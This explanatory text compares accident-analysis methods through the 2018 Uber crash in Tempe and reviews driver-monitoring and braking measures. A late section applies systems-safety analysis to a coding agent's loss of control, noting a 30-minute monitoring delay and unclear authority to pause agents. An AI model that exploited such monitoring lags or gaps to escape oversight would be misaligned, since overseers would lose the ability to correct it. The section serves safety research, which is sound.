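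A broader alternative is to sort incidents by how the harm came about. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies six mechanisms from a database of AI incidents. The three unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm. The Tempe accident involved at least an AI failure and a failure of oversight, so classifying it under a single mechanism would leave out part of the explanation.

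### Agreement between analysts

Counts of categories are useful only if different analysts give the same finding the same category. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each sort 100 findings into the four levels and agree on 70. If both put 60% of the findings under unsafe acts, 20% under preconditions and 10% under each of the other levels, they would agree on 42% by chance (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.70 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.48, which indicates much weaker agreement than the raw 70%.

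In *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system* (2010), Olsen and Shorrock tested the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS. Air traffic controllers coded incident reports, and agreement was low both between controllers and when the same controllers recoded the same reports months later. This was true for broad categories as well as detailed ones. The study covered one adaptation of HFACS in one kind of workplace. A 2015 review of published reliability studies by Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reached a more favourable conclusion, but two of the three had created HFACS.

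Training and clear written rules can raise agreement among analysts. If a company decided, for example, that every staffing decision counts as resource management, its analysts would classify Uber's move to one operator the same way, and the company could track such decisions over time. But their agreement would show only that they apply the same rule, not that the staffing decision caused the crash or that reversing it would prevent the next one.

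### Hindsight

Analysts also know the outcome of the accident they are studying. In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (2024), Appicharla, a British safety consultant, combines the Swiss cheese model with an older checklist method to analyse the Tempe collision. He warns of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome exaggerate what others could have foreseen. He also describes outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by its result rather than by how sensible it was at the time.

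Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". We can check this claim using only what Uber knew before 18 March 2018. Its training course included dummies that crossed the road like jaywalking pedestrians, and operators said they routinely met real ones. The company had already caught 18 operators using phones. Someone at Uber could therefore have foreseen that an operator would one day be looking at a phone as a pedestrian crossed.

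It is harder to argue that the tracking fault could have been foreseen. The published evidence does not show that anyone knew a person pushing a bicycle would make the classification switch back and forth and erase the person's tracking history. The earlier crash record would not have alerted anyone either. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car was the striking vehicle in only two, once when it hit a bent bollard and once when an operator steered into a parked car to avoid oncoming traffic.

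Uber's decision to remove the second operator was poor even on the information available at the time, because managers could have seen that they were not increasing checks on the operator who remained. Hindsight probably makes this decision look worse too. If nobody had died, managers might now cite it as a sensible use of a better tablet.

### Defences that fail together

Adding a defence looks very effective if the defences fail independently. If three such defences each fail on one occasion in ten, all three fail together on one occasion in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

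Now suppose that a shared condition, such as poor safety management, is present on 10% of occasions. Each defence fails 55% of the time when the condition is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. Each still fails one time in ten overall, but the chance that all three fail is now

0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.017,

or about 17 in 1,000. An analyst who examined each defence separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the danger by a factor of 17.

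The defences in Tempe depended on one another more closely. Turning on Uber's software disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber's designers made the software hold back its own emergency response because they expected the operator to act, but the operator may have stopped watching because the software usually drove without trouble. Camera checks should have caught an inattentive operator, but Uber did them so rarely that they offered little protection once it had removed the second operator from the car.

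*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, says the Swiss cheese model assumes that failure is random, and argues that safety science has moved beyond it. That criticism is fair to the image of drifting holes that happen to line up, but less fair to Reason's theory as a whole. His latent conditions can weaken several defences at once, as Uber's poor safety management did. The picture of separate slices makes this easy to forget, and HFACS does not correct the problem, because it classifies each finding separately and does not record how one produced another.

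*Unsafe at any AUC* also argues that designing out a hazard is better than adding controls against it. When Uber resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop and lowered its maximum speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car has about 31% of the kinetic energy and braking distance it has at 45 mph. The lower speed therefore helps even if the software, the operator and the brakes all share a weakness. It does not remove the hazard, and it limits what the company can learn about driving on faster roads.

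### A latent error behind every accident

An investigator who looks far enough back will find something wrong in any organisation. Appicharla's study covers weaknesses in a British standard for vehicle trials, in an edition published four years after the crash. This is legitimate because he is looking for lessons for future trials, but that edition cannot have contributed to a death in Arizona in 2018. He also notes that some researchers, including Reason, object to concentrating on high-level causes at the expense of front-line errors. He classes their objection as another latent factor, which leaves his method with no obvious stopping point.

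Reason had come to share some of this concern. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he suggested that attention might have shifted too far towards causes remote from the event. In *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents* (2006), he, Erik Hollnagel and Jean Paries pointed out that remote factors affect many systems at once, that managers can often do little about them, and that they do not distinguish an organisation about to have an accident from one operating normally.

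That last point suggests checking whether companies without a fatal crash had each latent error too. By the end of 2019, only 16 developers had sent the federal regulator a voluntary safety report, while 62 held permits to test in California. The lack of such a report therefore did little to set Uber apart. Testing with one operator may have been more distinctive. All the developers testing in Pennsylvania in 2019 used two, although by then they had the Tempe crash to learn from. A condition that everyone shares can still kill people and be worth correcting, as the lack of seat belts in cars was, but its presence before one crash is weak evidence that it caused that crash.

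Defenders of the Swiss cheese model, including Larouzee and Le Coze, reply that critics expect too much of a picture designed for communication. Reason wanted managers and doctors to look beyond the last person to make a mistake, and a simple picture achieved that better than a technical diagram would have. In Tempe, the picture directs attention from the operator's phone to the empty passenger seat and the disabled brakes.

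This defence does not apply to HFACS, whose users treat the categories as data and base safety programmes on the counts. A coded table also does not help a company choose between repairs, because it gives the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking one line each. The simulations and track tests provide direct evidence that the brakes would probably have saved the pedestrian, but there is no comparable test of what a second person in the car would have done.

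## Analysing an accident as a failure of control

NTSB investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the performance of Uber's car in the Tempe crash, and its driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and delayed braking for a second because its engineers had designed it to do so. Methods that look for a failed part or a hole in a defence therefore don't fit the crash well.

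Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a control problem. A system is safe while its behaviour stays within limits called safety constraints. An accident happens when the people, software and organisations in charge do not adequately enforce those constraints. This can happen because a part breaks, but it can also happen when every part works as its designers specified.

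*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a learned model that helped choose which patients would get extra care, using the cost of their treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model could have done this harm even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

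### Controllers, feedback and process models

In STAMP, a controller is anything that gives commands to keep something else within limits. The term covers drivers, managers and government agencies as well as software, so it is much broader than "learned controller". A control action is one of those commands, such as pressing a brake pedal, assigning a shift or refusing a permit. Feedback is the information the controller receives about what it controls. The process model is the controller's picture of that thing's current state, which it uses to choose the next action.

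A thermostat is a simple controller. Its control action is to switch the boiler on or off, its feedback is the temperature at its sensor, and its process model is that the whole room is as warm as the sensor. If someone puts a lamp underneath it, the lamp warms the sensor, the thermostat keeps the boiler off, and the room goes cold although all three devices work.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out four conditions for control, drawn from Leveson's work. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. A person who shares control with an AI system also needs a model of how that system behaves. Many drivers on the Swedish test track lacked only this model. They knew they were responsible, could steer and could see the obstacle, but they expected the car to avoid it.

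When a process model is wrong, the resulting control action can be unsafe in four ways. Car crashes and near misses illustrate all four for the command to brake.

| How the control action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when it is needed | The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia did not brake for stopped cars |
| The controller gives it when it creates a danger | A Cruise car stopped in a junction in the path of an oncoming Prius |
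| It comes too early or too late | A Cruise car braked too late for an articulated bus |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove past them |

An analyst who works through all four has to consider needless braking as well as missed braking. A search for failed defences can easily overlook needless braking, because stopping looks cautious.

### The control structure in Tempe

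Leveson's method for investigating accidents is Causal Analysis using Systems Theory (CAST). The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controlled each part of the system, then asks why each controller's actions made sense given its feedback and its process model. The facts in the NTSB's report on Tempe fit a structure with five levels.

Regulators are at the top of the control structure. Arizona could have required developers to apply for permission to test and explain how they would manage the risks, but it had no such process, so it had little control over Uber's testing and received little feedback about it. The federal regulator, NHTSA, issued guidance and asked developers for voluntary safety reports.

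Uber's managers, at the next level, chose the route, wrote the rules, trained the operators and decided how many people sat in each car. The Tempe centre had 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators for each supervisor. Managers received data from the cars, reports that operators made on their tablets, and video from inside and outside the cars.

The operator could take over by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. She got feedback from the road, the tablet and audible alerts. Uber had built the car to sound an alert when it was about to leave the mapped area or when a sensor failed, but the software gave no alert when it detected an emergency and began its one-second delay.

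The vehicle is at the bottom of the control structure. The driving software controlled its steering, throttle and brakes, with feedback from one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Volvo's emergency braking would also have controlled the brakes, but it was off.

### Two controllers with the wrong picture

The constraint on the driving software was to keep enough distance to stop for, or steer around, anyone in the car's path or about to enter it. Its feedback was adequate because the sensors detected the pedestrian in time. But its process model was wrong and did not place her in the car's path until the last 1.5 seconds, partly because the software discarded its record of her earlier movement each time it changed her category.

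The direct fix is to keep an object's history when its category changes, which Uber did after the crash. An analyst using CAST might also ask what the software should do when it keeps reclassifying the same object. Slowing down whenever that happens would enforce the constraint even if the next error has a different cause, but it would also cause more needless braking.

Uber's managers had to enforce the constraint that every car in autonomous mode have someone watching the road and ready to take over. The camera that filmed the operator gave them a source of feedback, but they made little use of it. Uber said managers randomly checked the footage, but it could not document how often. It did regularly review video from the car's eleven outward-facing cameras, because its engineers needed that footage to develop the software.

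The managers appear to have believed that their operators generally watched the road. This operator had never been reprimanded, and at the end of 2017 she received an award for her overall performance. But Uber based such awards on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not on whether someone watched the road. With so few checks, the lack of complaints about her was weak evidence that she was attentive.

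The remedy is feedback that arrives early enough for someone to act on it. A manager who reviews the footage the next day may identify a bad habit, but too late to prevent a crash on the recorded trip. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB concluded that these changes began to address the lack of oversight.

CAST handles the software's error more easily than HFACS, a classification scheme with no clear place for the erased history. In CAST, software and managers are both controllers, so the analyst asks the same questions about each. The answers are less certain for people, because the analyst has to infer the managers' and the operator's beliefs from what they did, whereas the car's log recorded what the software had calculated at each moment.

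### Finding the gap before the crash

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the same ideas before an accident. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. The analyst then draws the control structure and asks how each control action could be unsafe in each of the four ways. Finally, the analyst works out what might cause each unsafe action and writes a requirement to prevent it.

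Suppose an analyst at Uber had applied this method in early 2018. One loss is the death of a pedestrian. The matching hazard is a car within its stopping distance of a person in its path. The control action is hard braking by the software, and the analyst asks when the software might fail to brake.

Under Uber's rules, the software treated a situation as an emergency when braking within its limits (7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³) could no longer prevent a collision. After a one-second delay, it would brake hard only if braking within those same limits could prevent the collision. Travelling for another second at almost full speed made that even less likely. The software could therefore brake hard only if something had changed during the delay, for example if the person had moved out of the way, or if the first estimate had been wrong.

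The analyst could also have calculated when this problem would arise. At 20 m/s, or about 45 mph, the highest speed Uber allowed in testing, braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to build up fully. By then the car has slowed to 15.1 m/s. Its total stopping distance is

(20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6) + 15.1²/(2 × 7) ≈ 26 + 16 = 42 metres.

If the software first recognised that someone was in the car's path when they were less than 42 metres away, and it could not steer around them, avoiding a collision depended on the operator. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, so an operator braking that hard would need about 22 metres to stop. That leaves 20 metres, or one second, to start braking, which is less than half the average takeover time in highly urgent experiments.

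A watchful operator could have seen the person and braked or steered before the software recognised the danger. But Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. An operator who followed that instruction would have had less time to avoid the collision.

From this, the analyst could have written requirements to alert the operator as soon as the delay begins and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the speed of impact. Uber adopted the braking change after the crash. The analyst could have reached both requirements without imagining a woman pushing a bicycle, so this criticism is less vulnerable to hindsight than most criticisms of the design. But Uber's engineers had added the delay on purpose. Using STPA, they would have seen how little time it left the operator, but they might still have accepted the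 risk.

The erased history would have been harder to find. STPA prompts the analyst to ask what could make the predicted path wrong. Only someone who knew the tracking code could have answered that a change of category would, so the analysis depends on including an engineer with that knowledge.

### What AcciMap and FRAM make visible

AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, arranges the decisions and events behind an accident on levels that run from government down to equipment and surroundings. Arrows show how each one influenced others, including how decisions made far from the road contributed to a crash. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues used it to analyse the Tempe crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. In their account, Uber had planned to test in California, but regulators there revoked its vehicle registrations in a dispute over permits. Arizona's governor then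 encouraged the company to test in his state. Their map contains 39 decisions, actions and events, and a chart before it lists 19 people and organisations that could have influenced them.

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from ordinary work. The analyst lists the functions a system must perform, such as monitoring the road or classifying an object, and how each one depends on others. How each function is performed varies from day to day, usually without harm, but several variations can coincide and reinforce one another. FRAM is therefore useful for accidents in which nobody did anything very unusual. For example, a pedestrian takes a short cut while an operator looks down for a few seconds and the software takes slightly longer than usual to classify an object.

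Stanton and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to identify 13 functions in the Tempe crash, and judged that seven had not worked as safe operation required. Their analysis includes the pedestrian not checking for traffic and the operator not monitoring the road, so it reads more like a list of failures than a study of ordinary variation. To show what was ordinary, they would have needed observations of trips on which nothing went wrong. FRAM also leaves out government and regulators, so it would not explain why Arizona had no approval process.

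### Eight methods, one crash

Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to the crash: AcciMap, FRAM, CAST, HFACS, fault trees, bow-tie diagrams, a method that plots events on a timeline, and one that maps networks of tasks, people and information. They recommended AcciMap for investigating road collisions in Britain.

The comparison cannot show whether the methods lead to different recommendations, because the researchers drew up recommendations only from the AcciMap. The findings overlap heavily, and most methods identified the phone, the disabled Volvo brakes, the misclassification and a brick path that looked like a crossing. The methods differ mainly in scope. The bow-tie diagram and the timeline contain little about management or government, while AcciMap and CAST extend to missing national and international standards.

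The 21 recommendations in the AcciMap list can be roughly compared with the six that the NTSB issued. Both lists include state review of a developer's plans before the state allows it to test. The NTSB also asked Uber to complete a safety management system, and left the details to the company. The AcciMap list is more specific, and includes a second driver with a second set of controls, a fence along the central reservation, and putting phones in the glovebox before the car moves. But the two lists also rest on different facts, so the method alone does not explain the differences.

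Stanton and colleagues worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and from news articles. They describe the road as unlit and recommend better lighting, but NTSB investigators who visited at night found that the street lights would have lit the pedestrian's path well enough for the operator to see her. They also recommend leaving the car's safety systems intact, but do not address the conflict between Volvo's radars and Uber's. Their account of the crash omits the one-second delay and the erased history, so their recommendations address neither. A better method could not have made up for these missing facts.

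Their CAST analysis also attributes the crash mainly to failures of control rather than of feedback. The final report puts more weight on missing feedback, including the alert that came too late and the video that managers rarely watched. Two analysts can therefore apply CAST to the same crash and emphasise different failures, here partly because one had better evidence.

The case for AcciMap rests on the researchers' own ratings. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) presents a version of the study for a British road-safety project and describes the comparison as one of expert judgement. One set of criteria came from Rasmussen's seven principles of accident causation. AcciMap satisfied six, which Stanton and colleagues admit is perhaps unsurprising, since Rasmussen also invented AcciMap.

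### From neural networks to coding agents

The car in the Tempe accident had learned parts, but the methods treat those parts much like any other software. Later work has examined how well the methods suit a controller that is mainly a trained network. An early example, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), applied STPA to a planned flight test before the system was built. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, would steer an aircraft into formation with a piloted aircraft. Separate run-time assurance software would check the network's commands and change any that risked a collision or took the aircraft out of its permitted area. A safety pilot could take over at any time.

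Part of the work was to define the constraint precisely. An aircraft at exactly the minimum permitted distance from another is still within the limit, but if it is closing too fast to turn away, a collision is already unavoidable. The assurance software therefore has to keep the aircraft in states from which it can stay safe, which is a stricter requirement than being safe now. Uber's software had no equivalent rule to make the car slow down while it still had room to stop.

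Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts to help analysts find ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. The prompts cover each part of a control loop, including the controller's decision rules, its process model, the sensors and any delays. Barrett and colleagues also point out that an AI can be the controller in one loop and the thing under control in another. A coding agent, for example, controls a company's files while an engineer controls the agent. Their framework covers only a simple loop in normal operation and leaves out groups of agents and systems that modify themselves.

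Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent used inside a typical AI company, which they invented from public documents. They applied STPA, FRAM and a related method for early designs. With the early-design method, they found about 50 gaps in the published rules. For example, the documents mention a power to pause or restrict an agent without naming who holds it, and they name someone who can expand an agent's use but nobody who can reduce it. A real company may have filled these gaps internally, so the findings concern what outsiders can verify.

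The analysis also identified delays that could make a correct response useless, including a 30-minute delay in monitoring. If an agent makes one change a minute, it can make 30 before anyone learns that the first was harmful. The response may come too late even if the monitor and the person responding both work correctly. A test of the model alone would miss this, because the fault lies in how quickly the parts of the system act relative to one another.

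### When nobody can read the process model

The most serious difficulty with learned components is examining their process model. Uber's software worked in stages and logged an object's category and predicted path at each moment, so investigators could see exactly where these were wrong. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may keep no such record. An analyst can see that it did not brake but may not be able to tell whether it failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted her path wrongly or gave too little weight to avoiding her.

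Much of STPA still works when the controller is a learned network. Its four questions about a control action concern what the controller does, so an analyst can list the dangerous commands without examining the network's internals. Hobbs and colleagues go further and use separate software to enforce the constraint. An analyst can read that software's process model because it consists largely of the positions and speeds of two aircraft.

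This solution is harder to apply on a road. In the flight test, the other aircraft follows a planned manoeuvre, and the safety pilot takes over if other traffic comes close. A car's assurance software would have to locate pedestrians and work out where they are heading, probably with another learned model. The unreadable process model would then have moved from the driving software to the software that checks it. STPA is therefore more reliable for specifying what a learned controller must never do than for explaining why it might do it. Engineers need that explanation to decide whether the remedy is more training data, a different objective or another sensor.

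### Boundaries, probabilities and proof

The analyst also decides where the system ends. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will occur. If the system includes only the software, engineers can adjust its outputs until they meet a statistical test of fairness. If it also includes the police, the analyst can see a feedback loop in which officers make more arrests in districts they already patrol heavily, and those arrests become training data for the next version.

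An analyst of the Tempe crash has to decide whether the control structure should include the city, which laid the brick path, and where to put Volvo, which enabled Uber to switch off the car's automatic emergency braking. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different structures and find different hazards. They argue that the methods let others inspect these judgements. That helps a reader who has time to check the diagram, but two companies' analyses could still be hard to compare.

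STPA also does not rank its findings by probability. A developer who receives 50 findings and can act on only five needs separate estimates of harm and cost. Leveson's followers consider this an acceptable drawback. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that organisations often multiply low failure rates that manufacturers have merely asserted, then ignore the risk because the result is tiny. Carlucci and colleagues add that there is no accepted way to break the loss of control of an AI system into measurable steps, and that no catastrophic case has yet occurred from which to estimate a rate.

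These arguments are strongest where data are scarce and weaker for cars, because developers can count how often drivers look away, software misclassifies objects or the car brakes unnecessarily. Uber could have estimated from its own logs how often the one-second delay began and how often the danger was real. Using STPA would have led Uber to check this, and the counts would have shown how urgently the rule needed changing.

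There is little evidence that these methods prevent accidents. Stanton and colleagues found little or no information on the reliability or validity of most of the eight methods they compared. The three studies of learned components do not provide that evidence, because they covered a planned flight test, a framework with a worked example and an imaginary company. Two of them also share an author, so they are not fully independent. Serious accidents are too rare for most companies to compare their records before and after adopting STPA. A more practical test would give analysts the design documents of a system that later crashed, without telling them about the crash. It would count how many analysts identified the hazard that caused the crash and how many false leads they produced.

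## What safety measures have achieved

Some of the safety measures prompted by accident analyses try to make the supervisor more attentive, some change the conditions of the job, and others let the machine stop itself. The evidence for them ranges from crash records covering millions of cars to what people at one company remember from a few weeks of video.

### What investigators recommend

Hospitals have a useful record of the actions investigators recommend, because they carry out many root-cause analyses, which look for the underlying causes of harm to a patient. Many hospitals grade these actions on a scale developed at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The scale adapts the hierarchy of controls from industrial safety, which ranks removing a hazard above guarding against it with equipment, and equipment above rules and training. It rates changing a device to make a mistake physically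 difficult as strong, adding staff or a checklist as intermediate, and training, warnings and new policies as weak.

In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (2018), Hibbert and colleagues graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 root cause analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 analyses from an American academic medical centre. Of the 731 proposed solutions, 20% were training, about 20% were process changes and 15% reinforced an existing policy. The same types of event kept recurring after the hospital analysed them.

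Neither study shows that strong actions prevent more harm than weak ones, because both only sorted actions by type. The scale rests mainly on engineering reasoning. A connector that does not fit the wrong tube works even when the nurse is tired, while a memo works only if the nurse remembers it. This reasoning is plausible, but a grade is a prediction of an action's effect, not a measurement of it. Some measures are also hard to grade. A second operator in a test car could count as extra staff (intermediate) or as a double check (weak).

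### Training and second operators

The Swedish test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues come close to testing directly whether instruction helps. Five of the 16 drivers (31%) who had only read a manual hit the obstacle, as did 16 of the 60 (27%) who had taken a half-hour class that showed them this kind of hazard. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference, but the class left many drivers unprepared.

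There is stronger evidence for giving people practice at catching failures than for giving them information about failures. In Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments, practice on frequent targets with feedback was the only remedy that worked. An employer could give test operators or remote workers this kind of practice with recorded or simulated failures, but a car company would find it much harder to do the same for owners.

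No published trial appears to have measured what a second operator adds in a test car. In one set of experiments, searching in pairs did not help, but the experiments did not test a second operator's other duties, such as keeping records. Uber put a second operator back in its cars after the Tempe crash, but it also changed the software, the route and the speed, so the second operator's effect cannot be determined from Uber's later record.

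### How drivers adapt to alerts and lockouts

An attention alert prompts a driver to look up or touch the wheel, and a lockout disables the system if the driver ignores the alerts. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people adapted to both while using a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before, and each received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road.

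The car monitored the driver's attention mainly by measuring force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it displayed a message and a flashing light. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, and finally it slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, and 98% ended at the first stage, before any sound.

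| Week | Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The rate of escalations fell by 64%, but first-stage alerts rose by 26%. In the seconds around those alerts, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also spent more time looking away and doing other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the car and how little they had to do to silence its alerts. In 3% of cases they nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

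The number of alerts is a poor measure of inattention. In about half of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect it. Lockouts became rarer, but this is weak evidence that drivers learn from losing the system. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes.

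The study had no group without alerts, so it cannot show how inattentive these drivers would have been without them, and it did not measure crashes. A companion study, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo for a month. Two groups became more distracted over the month. A third group, who drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders, did not, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had also recruited that group differently, and could not attribute the result to the update.

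IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that none of the 14 systems rated met all of the institute's requirements for driver monitoring, though Ford's came very close. The ratings compare each design with what the institute's researchers think a good one should do. They do not measure crashes, and Ford's monitor gave no alert in the last seconds of either BlueCruise crash.

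### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, to change how the system supervised drivers. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

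The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- An optional setting lets one pull of a lever switch on steering and cruise control together. A driver who then overrides the steering by accident cancels both and feels the car slow down.
- The car checks attention more strictly when it approaches traffic controls off the highway.
- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot comes on.
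- Drivers who repeatedly ignore alerts lose Autopilot for a week.
- In two models, the alerts are larger and higher on the screen.

None of these measures stops a driver from using Autopilot off the highway, although that was one of the problems Tesla was addressing. The first addresses mode confusion when the steering assistance switches off but the cruise control stays on. Ford and Nissan avoid this by leaving the steering assistance on when the driver makes small corrections. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the institute, describes a survey of 1,260 owners that gives this design some support, but the survey relies on what owners reported about themselves.

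On 25 April 2024, less than five months after Tesla filed the recall, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. It had counted 20 crashes of cars with the update installed. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. Drivers had to turn on one part of the remedy themselves and could turn it off again, even while driving. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left related updates out of the recall. Fortune (2024) reported that Philip Koopman doubted there was much analysis showing that the changes would improve safety.

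Twenty crashes do not prove that the recall failed, because that depends on how far the updated cars had driven and how often they would have crashed without the update. The covered-camera test also provides little evidence about cars whose cameras have a clear view of the driver. NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing figures, including weekly mileage with and without the remedy, counts of warnings, and any prediction of how many crashes the first item would prevent. An analyst could use these figures to compare crash rates before and after the update, though other updates and the change of season would complicate the comparison.

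NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early October 2026. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars by late January, but this figure measures installation, not effect. Outsiders cannot easily do the analysis. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the narrative and the operating-domain field from its federal report on a fatal crash in Missouri in April 2025.

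A closed investigation does not necessarily provide an estimate of what a safety measure achieved. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into a Tesla feature that moves a car around a parking area while its owner watches, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The agency cited software fixes and the low frequency and severity of the incidents, but said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect.

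### Limits on speed and place

Researchers have for decades measured the effect of lower speeds in ordinary traffic. In the power model of Göran Nilsson, a Swedish road-safety researcher, the number of fatal crashes on a road changes with roughly the fourth power of the average speed. If average speed falls by 10%, fatal crashes should fall by about 34%, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. Later estimates of the exponent for city streets are lower.

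The model applies to a change in the speed of all traffic on a road. A company that slowed only the cars with automation engaged might gain less, because other drivers would overtake them.

A limit on the operating domain is harder to evaluate. If a car's automated steering is unavailable on a rural road, the owner will usually drive that road by hand, so the restriction helps only if driving by hand is safer there than supervising the system. An evaluation therefore has to count crashes on all of the owner's miles, not only those driven with the system engaged. Otherwise any restriction would appear to work, even one that increased crashes overall.

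### Google's decision to remove the supervisor

Google chose to remove the human supervisor. In 2012 it lent self-driving cars to employees outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention at all times and knew that cameras were filming them, according to a monthly report the project published in October 2015. They still came to trust the cars quickly, and one turned round to search the back seat at 65 mph. John Krafcik, who led Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told reporters in 2017 that the videos also showed people napping and putting on makeup. Google abandoned the highway product and concentrated on cars that would need no driver.

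The account is believable because these volunteers had good reason to behave well. But Google did not publish how many lapsed or how often, reported no crashes, and described the trial years later, when it was promoting driverless cars. The trial supports the claim that promises and cameras do not keep people attentive, but it could not show that a driverless car would be safer.

Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes, the largest effect in this field. But a manufacturer that removed the steering wheel from an existing car with partial automation could not expect the same result, because it would lack the rest of Waymo's service.

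### Automatic emergency braking

Emergency braking has the best field evidence of any measure here. The newest large estimate comes from PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and eleven car manufacturers that share data through MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states.

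PARTS does not know how far each car was driven, so it estimates exposure from another kind of crash. A car that is on the road more will be hit from behind more often, and its own emergency braking should make little difference to that. The analysts therefore compare how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hits them from behind:

effectiveness = 1 − (striking / struck, with the feature) / (striking / struck, without it)

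In an invented example, cars without the feature hit another car 1,000 times and are hit 1,000 times, a ratio of 1. Equipped cars hit another car 600 times and are hit 1,200 times, a ratio of 0.5, so the estimated effectiveness is 50%. PARTS also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather, speed limit and type of vehicle.

| Feature | Crashes counted | Reduction | 95% interval |
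|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | All front-to-rear, as the striking car | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Emergency braking | Fatal or serious front-to-rear | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
| Lane-departure warning alone | Single car leaving the road | 2% | −0.5 to 4.7% |
| Warning plus lane-keeping assistance | Single car leaving the road | 5.3% | 3.1 to 7.4% |

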